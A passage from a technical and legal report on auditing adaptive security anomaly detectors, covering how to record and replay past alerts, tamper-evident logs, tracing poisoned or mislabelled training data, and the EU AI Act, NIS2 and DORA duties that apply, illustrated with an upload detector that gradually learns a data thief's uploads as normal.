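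The notice covers both the detector's behaviour and the data behind it. The line about the unreviewed alerts is probably the most important, because it shows the analyst that the detector now treats these uploads as normal even though nobody checked where they went.

By then the account has sent out 6,400 MB, so an earlier warning would be better. After the fifth update, the software could already calculate that the uploads will stop raising alerts after eleven more of the same size.

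## Records needed to reconstruct a past decision

By the seventeenth day of the backup job, the detector that raised the first alert has gone through 16 updates. An auditor can still recover that alert's score by replay, which means restoring the version of the detector that raised it and running the recorded event through that version. Replay works if the team kept the event's features and the detector's parameters as they were at the time of scoring, along with the threshold, the code version, and the random seed if the detector uses random numbers. To reproduce the explanation, the auditor also needs the explanation method's settings and reference data.

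Goncalves and Correia (2025) observe that research on explanation methods such as SHAP and LIME rarely specifies how to log explanations, version them or link them to decisions. Their preprint, *The Technical–Regulatory Correspondence Matrix*, uses network anomaly detection as its example.

### One alert, field by field

For the first 400 MB upload, a sufficient record could look like this:

| Field | Value | Purpose |
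| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | Account 4417, uploads of 3 March | Identifies what the detector scored |
| Feature value | 400 MB | Input to the score |
| Feature code | Version 12 | Fixes how software turned log entries into "megabytes uploaded" |
| Detector state | Mean 100 MB, spread 20 MB, before that day's update | Parameters of the score |
| Threshold | 3 | Turns the score into a verdict |
| Scoring code | Version 31, update weight 0.1 | Fixes the formula and the update rule |
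| Random seed | None | This detector draws no random numbers |
| Environment | Processor type, library versions | Helps to explain small numerical differences |
| Score and verdict | 15.0, alert | Lets the auditor check the replay |
| Explanation | Starting score 0, volume +15 | Shows what the analyst could see at the time |
| Explanation method | SHAP, with software version and settings | Lets the auditor recompute the explanation |
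| Reference data | Identifier of the stored sample, average 100 MB | Fixes the comparison behind the explanation |
| Analyst's verdict | None yet | Later holds the name, date and reason |

The auditor uses these fields to calculate (400 − 100) / 20 = 15, which matches the recorded score because the software saved the state before the day's update. If it had saved the state afterward, the mean would be 130 MB and the replay would give 13.5. The auditor would notice the discrepancy only because the record also includes the original score.

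A name such as "upload detector, production" can't replace the version fields. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a report on training large language models, notes that a service's name and address identify where to send a request, and that several versions of a model can run under the same name. It recommends writing the record as each step runs, because people may change or forget the details later. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends identifying models by revisions that nobody can change, and adding a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents) of the important files. It warns that a rerun may still not match the original byte for byte.

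### Full snapshots, or checkpoints with replayed updates

A team can save the whole detector after every update, or it can save occasional checkpoints along with the data for every update and rebuild the versions in between when somebody asks for them.

For the upload detector, a checkpoint from the morning of the first alert holds a mean of 100 MB. Replaying the five logged uploads of 400 MB brings it to 223 MB, as in the original run. The log must be complete. If one upload is missing, the rebuilt mean is 203 MB, and the next 400 MB upload scores 9.8 instead of 8.9. The log must also preserve the order of uploads. Starting from 100 MB, an upload of 400 MB followed by one of 100 MB gives a mean of 127 MB, while the reverse order gives 130 MB.

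Full snapshots avoid these problems but take more space. Suppose a company keeps a mean and a spread for each of 40 features on 50,000 accounts, at 8 bytes per number:

50,000 × 40 × 2 × 8 bytes = 32 MB

Hourly snapshots take up about 280 GB a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. A neural network with 100 million 4-byte parameters takes up 400 MB, so saving it hourly requires about 3.5 TB a year.

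| What the team saves | Space for a year |
| --- | --- |
| All baselines, every hour | 280 GB |
| All baselines once a day, plus one new value per feature and account every hour | 152 GB |
| Only the account's own baselines, with each of 134,000 alerts a day | 31 GB |
| The neural network, every hour | 3.5 TB |
| The neural network, once a night | 146 GB |

Saving baselines only for accounts that raise alerts takes little storage, at 640 bytes per account. But the auditor could then replay only alerts. If a theft raised no alert, nobody could find out what the detector had learned about that account by then. A neural network can't be saved account by account, because all accounts share its parameters. But it has to be saved only when it changes, so a team that retrains nightly needs only 146 GB.

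Compression can reduce these figures. *ModelHub* (2016) notes that successive versions of a model often have similar parameters, so software can store the differences instead of full copies. *MGit* (Hao, Mendoza and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that stores related models in a graph showing which was derived from which, and reduces the graph's storage by up to a factor of seven. Storage becomes a serious obstacle only with far larger models. *Trillion Parameter AI Serving Infrastructure for Scientific Discovery* (2024) considers even daily full copies of a trillion-parameter model prohibitively expensive.

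Since a security detector is so much smaller, missing versions are more likely to result from a default setting than from a lack of storage. Elastic sells an anomaly detector that keeps adapting, and *Reverting to a model snapshot*, from the documentation for an earlier version, explains how to restore an old state. By default, Elastic keeps only the first snapshot of each day once snapshots are more than a day older than the newest, and deletes each remaining snapshot after ten days. On the morning of the seventeenth day, a team with these settings would no longer have the snapshot from the day of the first alert. Users can lengthen both periods or mark individual snapshots to keep.

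Restoring the snapshot can also destroy evidence. When a user reverts a job, Elastic by default deletes all of the job's anomaly results from after the snapshot, although the user can rerun the analysis on the later data. The feature is meant for repairing detectors rather than auditing them, so an auditor should restore the snapshot to a separate copy instead of the live detector.

A checkpoint must also include everything the next update depends on. Training software for neural networks usually stores running averages of recent adjustments along with the parameters, and these averages affect the next step. *From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers restored a model partly or completely and continued training. None of the 32 partial restorations they compared recovered the full numerical state, while all 16 complete restorations recovered the later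 results.

### What breaks a replay

Many features come from lookup tables. A detector may look up an account's department, or the reputation of the address that received an upload, and either can change before an audit. Google's *Rules of Machine Learning* recommends logging the features when the model uses them. Hourly or daily copies of a table that changes slowly come close, but can still differ from what the model used. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a similar method for AI agents that call outside services. The software stores each answer under a hash of the request and reuses it during replay instead of calling the service again. A SOC would have to include the time in that key, since an address with a clean reputation on Monday can have a bad one by Friday.

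If the team stored no feature values, it has to recompute them from raw logs, which expire. To repeat Microsoft Sentinel's 180-day check for newly opened applications a year after the alert, an auditor would need logs up to 545 days old.

The same inputs may not produce the same score. Computers round the result of nearly every addition, so the order of additions can change the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums into many parts and combines them in an order that depends on the chip. *OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes determinism, which means getting exactly the same result on the same machine, from reproducibility across different hardware. The "deterministic mode" in most machine-learning software provides only determinism.

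*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that two generations of GPU may choose different routines for the same multiplication and round differently inside the chip. Ordinary processors vary too, according to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), which cites a study that found differences in accuracy when only the library version changed. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) found that on a single GPU, the result for one event can depend on which other events the software processes in the same batch. Special routines can remove this batch effect. *DiFR* (2025) explains that once this effect is removed and the model, software and device are fixed, a checker can rerun the model once and expect exactly the same numbers.

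Such differences are usually harmless for scoring. A change in the fifteenth digit can't turn a score of 15 into one below 3, and it could reverse a verdict only if the score were almost exactly at the threshold. A team could reasonably accept a replay that reproduces the verdict and the first six digits of the score.

Small differences matter much more when the auditor has to repeat the training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites experiments by Summers and Dinneen in which changing one bit in a network's starting parameters produced a very different final model. In one run in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, a single parameter differed after the first update, and after further training 52,128 parameters and all 1,017 predictions differed. The 63 stored values of the training error were still identical because the software kept them at lower precision, so anyone comparing only those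 values would have concluded that the two runs matched.

This is a good reason to store a neural network's trained parameters rather than recreate them from its seed and training data. Rounding differences matter less for the upload detector's moving average, because each update multiplies any error in the old mean by 0.9, so the error fades. For such a baseline, replaying updates from a checkpoint should work well even on different hardware.

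*NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording and replaying AI agent runs, guarantees identical output only if the original run was deterministic and the auditor has the same parameters, data and software environment. If a requirement is missing, the paper considers refusing to replay more useful than silently running a weaker replay. The system also saves each replay as a new record linked to the original. Both practices would suit a SOC, where a replay that mixes an old baseline with today's lookup tables can look convincing.

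### What hashes and signatures prove

An employee who stole data and can edit the alert records could make the alert look like a software fault by changing 400 MB to 140 MB and the score from 15 to 2. Hashes can expose the edit, because changing one digit of a record produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find another record with the same hash.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

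hash of record *n* = H(record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

If the thief edits record 500 out of 1,000, its hash changes, and so do the 500 after it. A thief who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the team has to regularly give the latest hash to somebody outside the thief's reach, such as an external auditor. If the thief then recomputes the chain, it will no longer end in the hash that the auditor holds.

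To check one record against the last hash in a chain, the auditor has to recompute every hash that follows the record. A Merkle tree makes this faster. The software hashes each record, then combines and hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until one top hash is left. With 1,048,576 records, the auditor needs only the record and 20 other hashes to recompute the top hash. The team can also prove that one record belongs to the log without revealing the others.

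A digital signature also identifies who vouched for a file. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a free system for signing software, computes a hash and then signs it. Sigstore also enters the signature in a public log called Rekor. The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, an open standard, applies this to machine-learning models with a signature that covers the hash of every file in the model's directory. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), the chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but operators must arrange the signature check themselves when they download a model.

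Every update to an adaptive detector needs a new hash and signature, or 8,760 of each a year if it updates hourly. Hashing a 32 MB snapshot takes well under a second on an ordinary computer. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) treats repeated signing as a serious burden, but it addresses models of up to a terabyte or more.

The signature also has to cover more than the parameters. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks that alter the unsigned templates and settings around a signed model. These attacks fail if the signature covers the whole package and the operator checks it at run time. In the upload example, raising the threshold from 3 to 20 in an unsigned settings file would suppress the 400 MB alert, but the signature on the parameters would still be valid.

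A matching hash proves only that nobody has altered the record since the team handed over the hash. The chain will still be valid if a bug counted the upload twice or the software crashed before writing an alert. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a Sigstore entry shows who signed a file but not which registry distributed it. Similarly, a signed snapshot doesn't prove that this version scored the event. To show that, the alert record has to name the version by its hash, and replaying the event through that version has to give the recorded score. To check for missing events, the team could compare the number of events in its log with a count from an independent source, such as the router.

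### How a wrong verdict becomes training data

Even when the records are sound and the replay matches, the detector's decision may have been wrong, and the auditor may want to know what training data led to the error. Analysts' mistakes are an obvious cause. If an analyst closes the 400 MB alert as a backup without checking, but the account's owner was stealing data, a detector that learns from analysts' verdicts will treat the next theft as more normal.

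A detector can also label new events itself and train on those pseudo-labels, usually keeping only the ones it is confident about. *ADAPT* (2025) explains that this is risky under drift because the pseudo-labels become less accurate, and training on the wrong ones makes the detector more confident in its mistakes. Researchers call this self-poisoning. *MORPH* (2024) tested an older Android malware detector that updates itself with pseudo-labels and found that the updates reduced its F1 score by 2.65%. Labels from human analysts lessened the effect in MORPH's own system. *LFreeDA* (2025) warns that such errors spread rapidly when the drift is severe.

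Missing labels also cause problems. Analysts mostly see events that raised alerts, so a missed theft usually gets no label, or the team counts it as normal. Google describes the same bias in spam filters and suggests letting a random 1% of messages past the filter to get cleaner labels. A SOC could similarly review a random sample of events that raised no alert, but attacks are so rare that this takes a lot of work. In Axelsson's example of a million records a day, a detector that catches 70% of the 20 hostile records misses six. Analysts who reviewed a random 1% would read about 10,000 records a day and find a missed hostile record roughly every 17 days.

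### From an error back to its training data

Errors are easiest to trace if the team has recorded the data's lineage, meaning where each training example came from and which versions of the detector learned from it. For every version, the team would store the version before it, the identifiers of the training events, and the source of each label (an analyst, a rule or the detector itself). aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the EU's AI Act, recommends unique identifiers for datasets and for each training run, so that a team can reconstruct how it produced a model. If the team discovers that an analyst closed an alert wrongly, it can list every version that used that verdict.

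Lineage shows which examples a version learned from, but not which of them caused the error. For the upload detector, we can calculate each example's effect exactly. After 30 daily uploads of 400 MB, another one scores 0.6. Replacing the most recent of the 30 with an ordinary 100 MB upload raises the score to 2.1, still below the threshold, and replacing any earlier one has less effect, so no single upload accounts for the missing alert. Replacing the two most recent together raises the score to 3.5, which triggers the alert.

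A neural network has no such simple formula, so researchers estimate each example's influence. TracInCP, which Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, describe, uses the gradients at saved checkpoints. An example's gradient gives the direction in which learning from it would push the parameters. If an example pushed them in the direction that makes the wrong verdict more likely, it gets a high influence:

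influence = sum over checkpoints of (weight × inner product of the two gradients)

A later method, GAS, replaces the inner product with cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' length. Suppose the wrong verdict has the gradient (1, 0), and two training examples have gradients of (10, 10) and (2, 0). Their inner products with the verdict's gradient are 10 and 2, so TracInCP ranks the first example higher. Their cosine similarities are 0.71 and 1, so GAS ranks the second higher, because its gradient points in the same direction as the verdict's, even though it is shorter than the first example's.

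Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, work with groups of examples instead. Their tool investigates data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples so that the model later makes a particular mistake. It starts from one such mistake:

1. It estimates how each training example affected the model's parameters, and sorts the examples into clusters by that effect.
2. It makes the model approximately "unlearn" one cluster.
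3. It checks whether the model still makes the mistake as confidently as before. If so, the cluster is innocent and the tool discards it.
4. It divides the remaining examples again and repeats the test until it can discard no more.

In one image test, step 3 clearly distinguished a poisoned cluster from an innocent one. The model's loss on the mistake (low when the model confidently gives the wrong answer) was 0.09 before unlearning, 0.02 after the model unlearned the innocent cluster, and 6.91 after it unlearned the poisoned one.

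Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. In one test, an attacker had poisoned a malware classifier's training data so that it accepted malicious programs with certain harmless-looking features. The figures for that test were 99.2% and 98.2%, and a trace took about 58 minutes. Of two existing defences that the researchers adapted for the same task, one found 15% of the poisoned examples, and only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. The other found none. Influence functions, an older way of estimating the effect of single examples, stayed below 69% on both measures in a simple image test.

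These results are impressive, but the tool will probably do less well in a SOC. It needs the full training data, the model and the exact input the model got wrong, all of which an adaptive detector tends to discard. Security data is also very unbalanced, with few attacks among many normal events. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, study models that several organisations train together without pooling their data. They also found that both Poison Forensics and GAS do worse on unbalanced training data, even when it is all in one place.

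Analysts' honest mistakes are a separate problem from planted data. Shan and colleagues designed their tool to stop when planted data didn't cause the error, and it did so for every ordinary error they tested. If analysts repeatedly closed the same kind of alert by mistake, the wrong labels might together affect the detector much as poisoned data does, but the experiments didn't cover this. The researchers also warn that an attacker could stage an error to frame an innocent data supplier, and they want a person to confirm any accusation.

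Rose and colleagues show that removing contributors one at a time can fail to identify who caused an error. If two contributors supply the same poisoned examples, removing either one leaves the other's copies in place, so the error remains and the test implicates neither. The test misses the single uploads in the 30-day example for a similar reason. UTrace instead scores each contributor by the gradients of their most relevant examples, and Rose and colleagues report that it was effective against ten attacks on image, text and malware data.

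A team that suspects bad labels but has no particular error to start from shouldn't use the detector trained on those labels to find them. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, tested this on photographs, with an attacker who changes 3% of the training labels and nothing else. They searched for false labels by looking for images labeled differently from similar images. Measuring similarity with the poisoned model gave an AUC of 0.546, hardly better than guessing, while using a public image model that had not been trained on those labels gave 0.967.

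Finding more of the bad labels didn't always produce a safer model. On two of four tests, a rival method ranked the false labels better than Dey and Islam's, but the attack succeeded more than twice as often against the model retrained on the data it kept. Dey and Islam recommend judging a clean-up by the retrained model. A SOC would do this by removing the suspect verdicts, retraining the detector and replaying known attacks against it.

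### When the team has to delete the data

All these records describe people. The history of account 4417, for example, shows when its user worked and how much data they sent. Some laws set minimum periods for keeping logs, but data-protection law can require a company to delete personal data. Goncalves and Correia leave the tension between the EU's AI Act and its data-protection regulation, the GDPR, to future work.

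Deletion also conflicts with a hash chain, which is designed to reveal missing records. A team can avoid this by keeping only the hashes in the chain and storing the records elsewhere, so that the chain remains valid when a record is deleted. The remaining hash may still reveal the record's contents, because someone could hash every plausible upload volume for the account and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing it prevents this, provided the team deletes the number along with the record.

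Sometimes the team can delete a name and still replay the decision. The upload detector's score needs only the volume, the mean, the spread and the threshold, so an auditor can reproduce the score of 15 without knowing whose account it was. But with the name deleted, nobody could ask the account's owner about the upload.

Deleting data makes checkpoints and replayed updates less useful for reconstructing a decision. If the company erases an account's daily uploads, nobody can rebuild the account's mean values between two checkpoints, whereas a full snapshot still contains them. But a snapshot of a person's baselines summarises their behaviour, so the duty to delete may cover it too.

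Tracing an error to its source is even harder without the training data, which privacy law may oblige contributors to delete after training. Rose and colleagues allow for this by having UTrace store compressed gradients during training and use those for the trace. A team has to decide in advance to store the gradients, since it can't compute them once the data has gone. Rose and colleagues release scores only for whole contributors, because a score for a single example could reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

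## What laws and standards require

A team that keeps none of these records may not be breaking any law. The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules for systems that keep learning, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Many security detectors are not in that class. For detectors that are, the duties start in December 2027 at the earliest.

### Which detectors count as high-risk

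Two of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act could cover a security detector. Point 2 covers safety components in the operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Point 4 covers employment, including systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour. A detector can also be high-risk as a safety component of certain regulated products, such as lifts.

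Most network detectors probably fall outside point 2. Under the Act's preamble, components meant "solely for cybersecurity purposes" should not count as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). In its page of examples, *Critical Infrastructure*, the European Commission applies this to a system that watches an electricity grid's communication networks for odd traffic and alerts security staff, independently of the equipment that controls the grid. The Commission puts this system outside the high-risk class. Goncalves and Correia nevertheless treat network anomaly detection at operators of essential services as high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with recital 55 unless the detector does more than security.

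Some anomaly detectors serve safety as well as cybersecurity. For example, a water company might use a detector to find intruders who tamper with its pressure sensors, while its operators also rely on the detector to notice dangerous pressure. Recital 55 of the EU AI Act gives water-pressure monitoring as an example of a safety component. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the Commission's draft guidelines list six kinds of safety function, including detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm.

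The Commission's examples are not much help in borderline cases. One high-risk system detects anomalies in an electricity grid's operating data and supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdowns. Another system, listed as not high-risk, also detects anomalies in grid data, for a human operator to check, and the Commission considers that it "lacks a direct safety function". The difference may be how critical the decisions are, but a vendor would struggle to apply that test.

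None of this guidance is binding. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no exemption by itself. The examples accompany the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although national authorities will probably follow the guidelines. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026.

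*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the binding definition of a safety component in July 2026. The definition now covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. The legislators did not add recital 55's cybersecurity exclusion to this definition, so someone could argue that a detector that misses an attack on a water plant has endangered people by failing. The likely reply is that the attacker caused the danger and that the recital still shows what the legislators intended.

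### Detectors that watch employees

Recital 55 concerns only safety components, so it gives no exemption under point 4. This matters for insider-threat detectors, which build a baseline for each employee. Point 4 covers systems intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of people at work, and its text has no exception for security.

A vendor could answer that its detector looks for stolen accounts and doesn't evaluate staff. That seems reasonable for the upload detector, which compares an account's uploads with that account's own past, but less convincing for a product that ranks employees by risk or for the insider-threat framework that gives each user a "trust score". Under the Act, the answer depends on the system's intended purpose, which includes what the vendor promises in its instructions and advertising. A customer can also change the purpose. If an employer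 starts using a network detector to judge its staff, and that use is high-risk, the employer takes on the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service.

The Act exempts some systems listed in Annex III from high-risk status if they pose little risk, for example because they only do preparatory work for a human assessment. But the law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the exemption never applies to a listed system that profiles people. EU data-protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their reliability or behaviour. Building a baseline for each employee probably fits that definition. Profiling alone does not make a detector high-risk, though, because the detector's purpose must also fall under Annex III.

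### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for safety components of regulated products. The European Union said the delay was needed because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to prepare.

A detector already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. Detectors intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

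It is hard to say what counts as a design change for an adaptive detector. The upload detector's mean changes every day, but the rule for updating it stays the same, so daily learning is probably not a design change. Replacing that rule with a neural network probably would be. The Omnibus doesn't resolve the many cases in between, such as adding a new feature at a scheduled retraining.

### What the logs must contain, and for how long

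*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, shows no change to the wording of the articles on logging, information for users, human oversight and feedback loops. These articles will bind providers of high-risk systems, and some related duties bind deployers, the organisations that use such systems. A company that builds a detector for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

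Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. As the European Commission's *Article 12* page sets out, the logs must capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a "substantial modification"
- helping the provider to monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer to monitor its operation

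The article doesn't list the fields a security detector must log. It doesn't mention parameters, thresholds, model versions, reference data or explanations for such a detector, and it doesn't require that decisions be replayable. It is more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. These must log the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

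Article 12 could also be read to require keeping old baselines. It requires a level of traceability appropriate to the system's purpose, and an investigator can hardly trace a decision to a baseline that no longer exists. A detector that overwrites its mean every day would therefore have to store the old values. A narrower reading is also plausible, because the article refers to recording events, not preserving the system's state, and a log entry such as "baseline updated, version 17" identifies the event. A team that wants to reproduce old scores will need the old values whichever reading a court adopts.

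Providers must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19, and deployers must do the same under Article 26. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's own control. If a cloud vendor holds the baselines and the customer receives only the alerts, the customer has no duty to keep the baselines.

Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. For the first 400 MB upload, on 3 March, the minimum would end on 3 September. An auditor who asked for the logs the following spring might find nothing, even though the team had met the minimum. The minimum does not apply where other EU or national law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. This allows personal data to be deleted earlier, but a team still has to work out when data-protection law requires that.

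Providers must keep the technical documentation much longer, for ten years after the system goes on the market. The documentation describes how the system works, and providers must keep it up to date. The auditor would find the formula for updating the mean there, but not the value of the mean on 3 March.

An authority can demand access to the logs a provider controls by making a reasoned request. The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office a stronger power to order a company to explain its system and to keep all the data and documents needed to assess compliance. This power covers only systems that fall under the AI Office, chiefly those built on a general-purpose AI model from the same company or group and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It could apply to a system that uses the vendor's own language model to write alert narratives, but not to a typical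 isolation forest.

### What users must know and be able to do

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the expected accuracy and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. The Act doesn't prescribe SHAP or any other explanation method, or set a test for how faithfully an explanation reflects the model.

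For the upload detector, useful instructions would include the update rule and a warning that a large upload repeated every day will eventually stop raising alerts. A customer who knew this could review the first few alerts before the detector adapted.

Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not settle the empirical question of whether explanations help these people notice errors.

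Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. When employers tell staff that a detector monitors their uploads, they needn't reveal its threshold. Knowing the threshold would help a thief stay below it.

### Feedback loops and poisoned baselines

Under Article 15, providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. A detector that trains on its own pseudo-labels clearly has this risk, as does one that learns from analysts' verdicts on the events it flagged.

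The upload detector is a harder case. Its mean includes every upload, flagged or not, so its outputs don't affect what it learns. If a thief's uploads gradually become normal, the cause is the input, not a feedback loop in the Act's sense. Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter a system's performance and, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning. These requirements fit better, but the thief may not be an outsider and may have raised the mean by stealing, without intending to manipulate the detector. The general duty to perform consistently throughout the system's lifecycle might still apply.

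### Changes that the provider planned in advance

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. If every update counted as a substantial modification, a detector that learns daily would need a new assessment every day, which would make it impractical to sell.

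The Act prevents this in two ways. First, it defines a substantial modification as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Second, Article 43(4) exempts changes to a learning system "and its performance" that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The provider must also list these changes in the instructions for users.

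The reference to performance suggests that describing the update rule isn't enough. Suppose the upload detector's documentation states that the mean moves by a tenth of the gap each day, and that the largest upload without an alert will stay below 300 MB. During the backup job, the sixth update raises that limit to just over 300 MB. This update follows the planned rule but puts the limit outside the planned range. Whether the update is a substantial modification then depends on whether the detector still meets the Act's requirements, for example on accuracy.

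For both critical infrastructure and employment, the provider carries out the assessment itself. It can therefore write a vague plan that covers almost any update, and no outside body has to approve the plan before the detector goes on sale.

For medical software, a 2022 change in US law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that the plan include a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan can cover changes that the software makes automatically.

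A similar plan for the upload detector would describe the daily update and its limits. Its protocol might require engineers to run recorded thefts through each new version and reject any version that missed one. The assessment would cover the risk that a thief slowly raises the account's mean. The FDA's recommendations do not bind manufacturers, but an approved plan limits which changes they can make without a new application. The useful difference from the AI Act is that a regulator reads the plan before the manufacturer makes the changes. The FDA process does not apply to security detectors outside medical devices.

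### A person's right to an explanation

Suppose an employer dismisses the user of account 4417 because of the alerts. If the detector is high-risk under point 4, Article 86 gives the employee a right to obtain from the employer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the employee considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

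Article 86 excludes the critical-infrastructure systems in point 2. If a water company's high-risk detector led it to cut off a contractor's access, the contractor would have no right to an explanation under this article. The exclusion may be justified because details of such a detector could help an attacker, but it covers every system in that category, even when an explanation would be harmless.

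The employer doesn't have to provide SHAP values. It could explain that the detector flagged 16 unusually large uploads and that a manager then examined where the files went. But if the employee disputed the alerts, the employer would need the version of the detector that raised them.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which has formally applied since August 2026. However, the right it grants probably has little practical effect until December 2027, because the rule that makes an Annex III system high-risk is postponed until then.

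The EU's data-protection regulation, the GDPR, already applies, whether or not a detector is high-risk. According to Goncalves and Correia's summary, an organisation that makes automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects must provide meaningful information about the logic involved and let people contest the decision and obtain human intervention. These duties mainly concern decisions made without real human involvement. They usually don't cover an alert that an analyst investigates, but they could cover software that automatically locks an employee out of essential systems.

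### Standards that are still in draft

Engineers will look to technical standards for the details missing from Article 12. *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, describes the draft international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, as it stood in December 2025. The draft calls for logs during normal operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The information to log includes error codes, error-handling steps, times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identifiers. An annex contains a sample data structure that developers can adapt.

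Most of these fields describe faults, but the upload detector can stop flagging theft without producing an error code. A component identifier could record the detector version if the team gave each version its own identifier. VDE's summary doesn't list the parameters among the information to log, but it mentions that systems that learn continuously need safeguards against drift and against learning from wrong data.

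ISO standards are voluntary. The draft European standard EN 18229-1 refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is meant to become a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Once the EU publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A provider may comply in another way but must demonstrate that it does.

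In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first two apply to an adaptive detector, which is both a possible target and a defensive tool. The profile is voluntary guidance that a team can use to set priorities, but it does not create a legal duty to store a baseline.

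### Reporting an incident

Two EU laws already require organisations to report serious incidents, whatever kind of detector they use. NIS2 is a directive, so it binds organisations through each country's own legislation. It covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, along with some smaller ones. DORA is a regulation that applies directly to banks, insurers and other financial companies, which follow its reporting rules instead of those in NIS2.

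| Report | NIS2 | DORA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First notice | Within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident | Within 4 hours of classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it |
| Second report | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of the first notice |
| Final report | Within one month of the second report | Within one month of the second report |

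If an analyst discovers on the seventeenth morning that the 400 MB uploads were theft, and the incident is serious enough to report, the deadlines run from that discovery, not from the first alert. The final report under NIS2 must describe the incident in detail, including the type of threat or the probable root cause. It could be due about seven weeks after the first upload, long after Elastic's default settings would have deleted that day's snapshot. Neither law specifically requires the team to keep a detector's old parameters, but without them the team may struggle to explain why the alerts stopped.

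Article 10 of DORA also requires financial companies to have mechanisms for promptly detecting anomalous activity, to define alert thresholds and to test the mechanisms regularly. A bank that used the upload detector could document a threshold of 3 and never change it, but the backup job would still raise the largest upload that passes without an alert. Results from a test run before the job would then no longer be accurate.

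## Controlling when and how the detector updates

The upload detector updates itself every day, and nobody approves the result. A security team could instead release new versions on a schedule, update only when the data has drifted and a person approves the update, or keep a frozen detector running beside the adaptive one. The choice affects how quickly the detector learns and how hard it is to tell later which version raised an alert.

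### Four policies and one backup job

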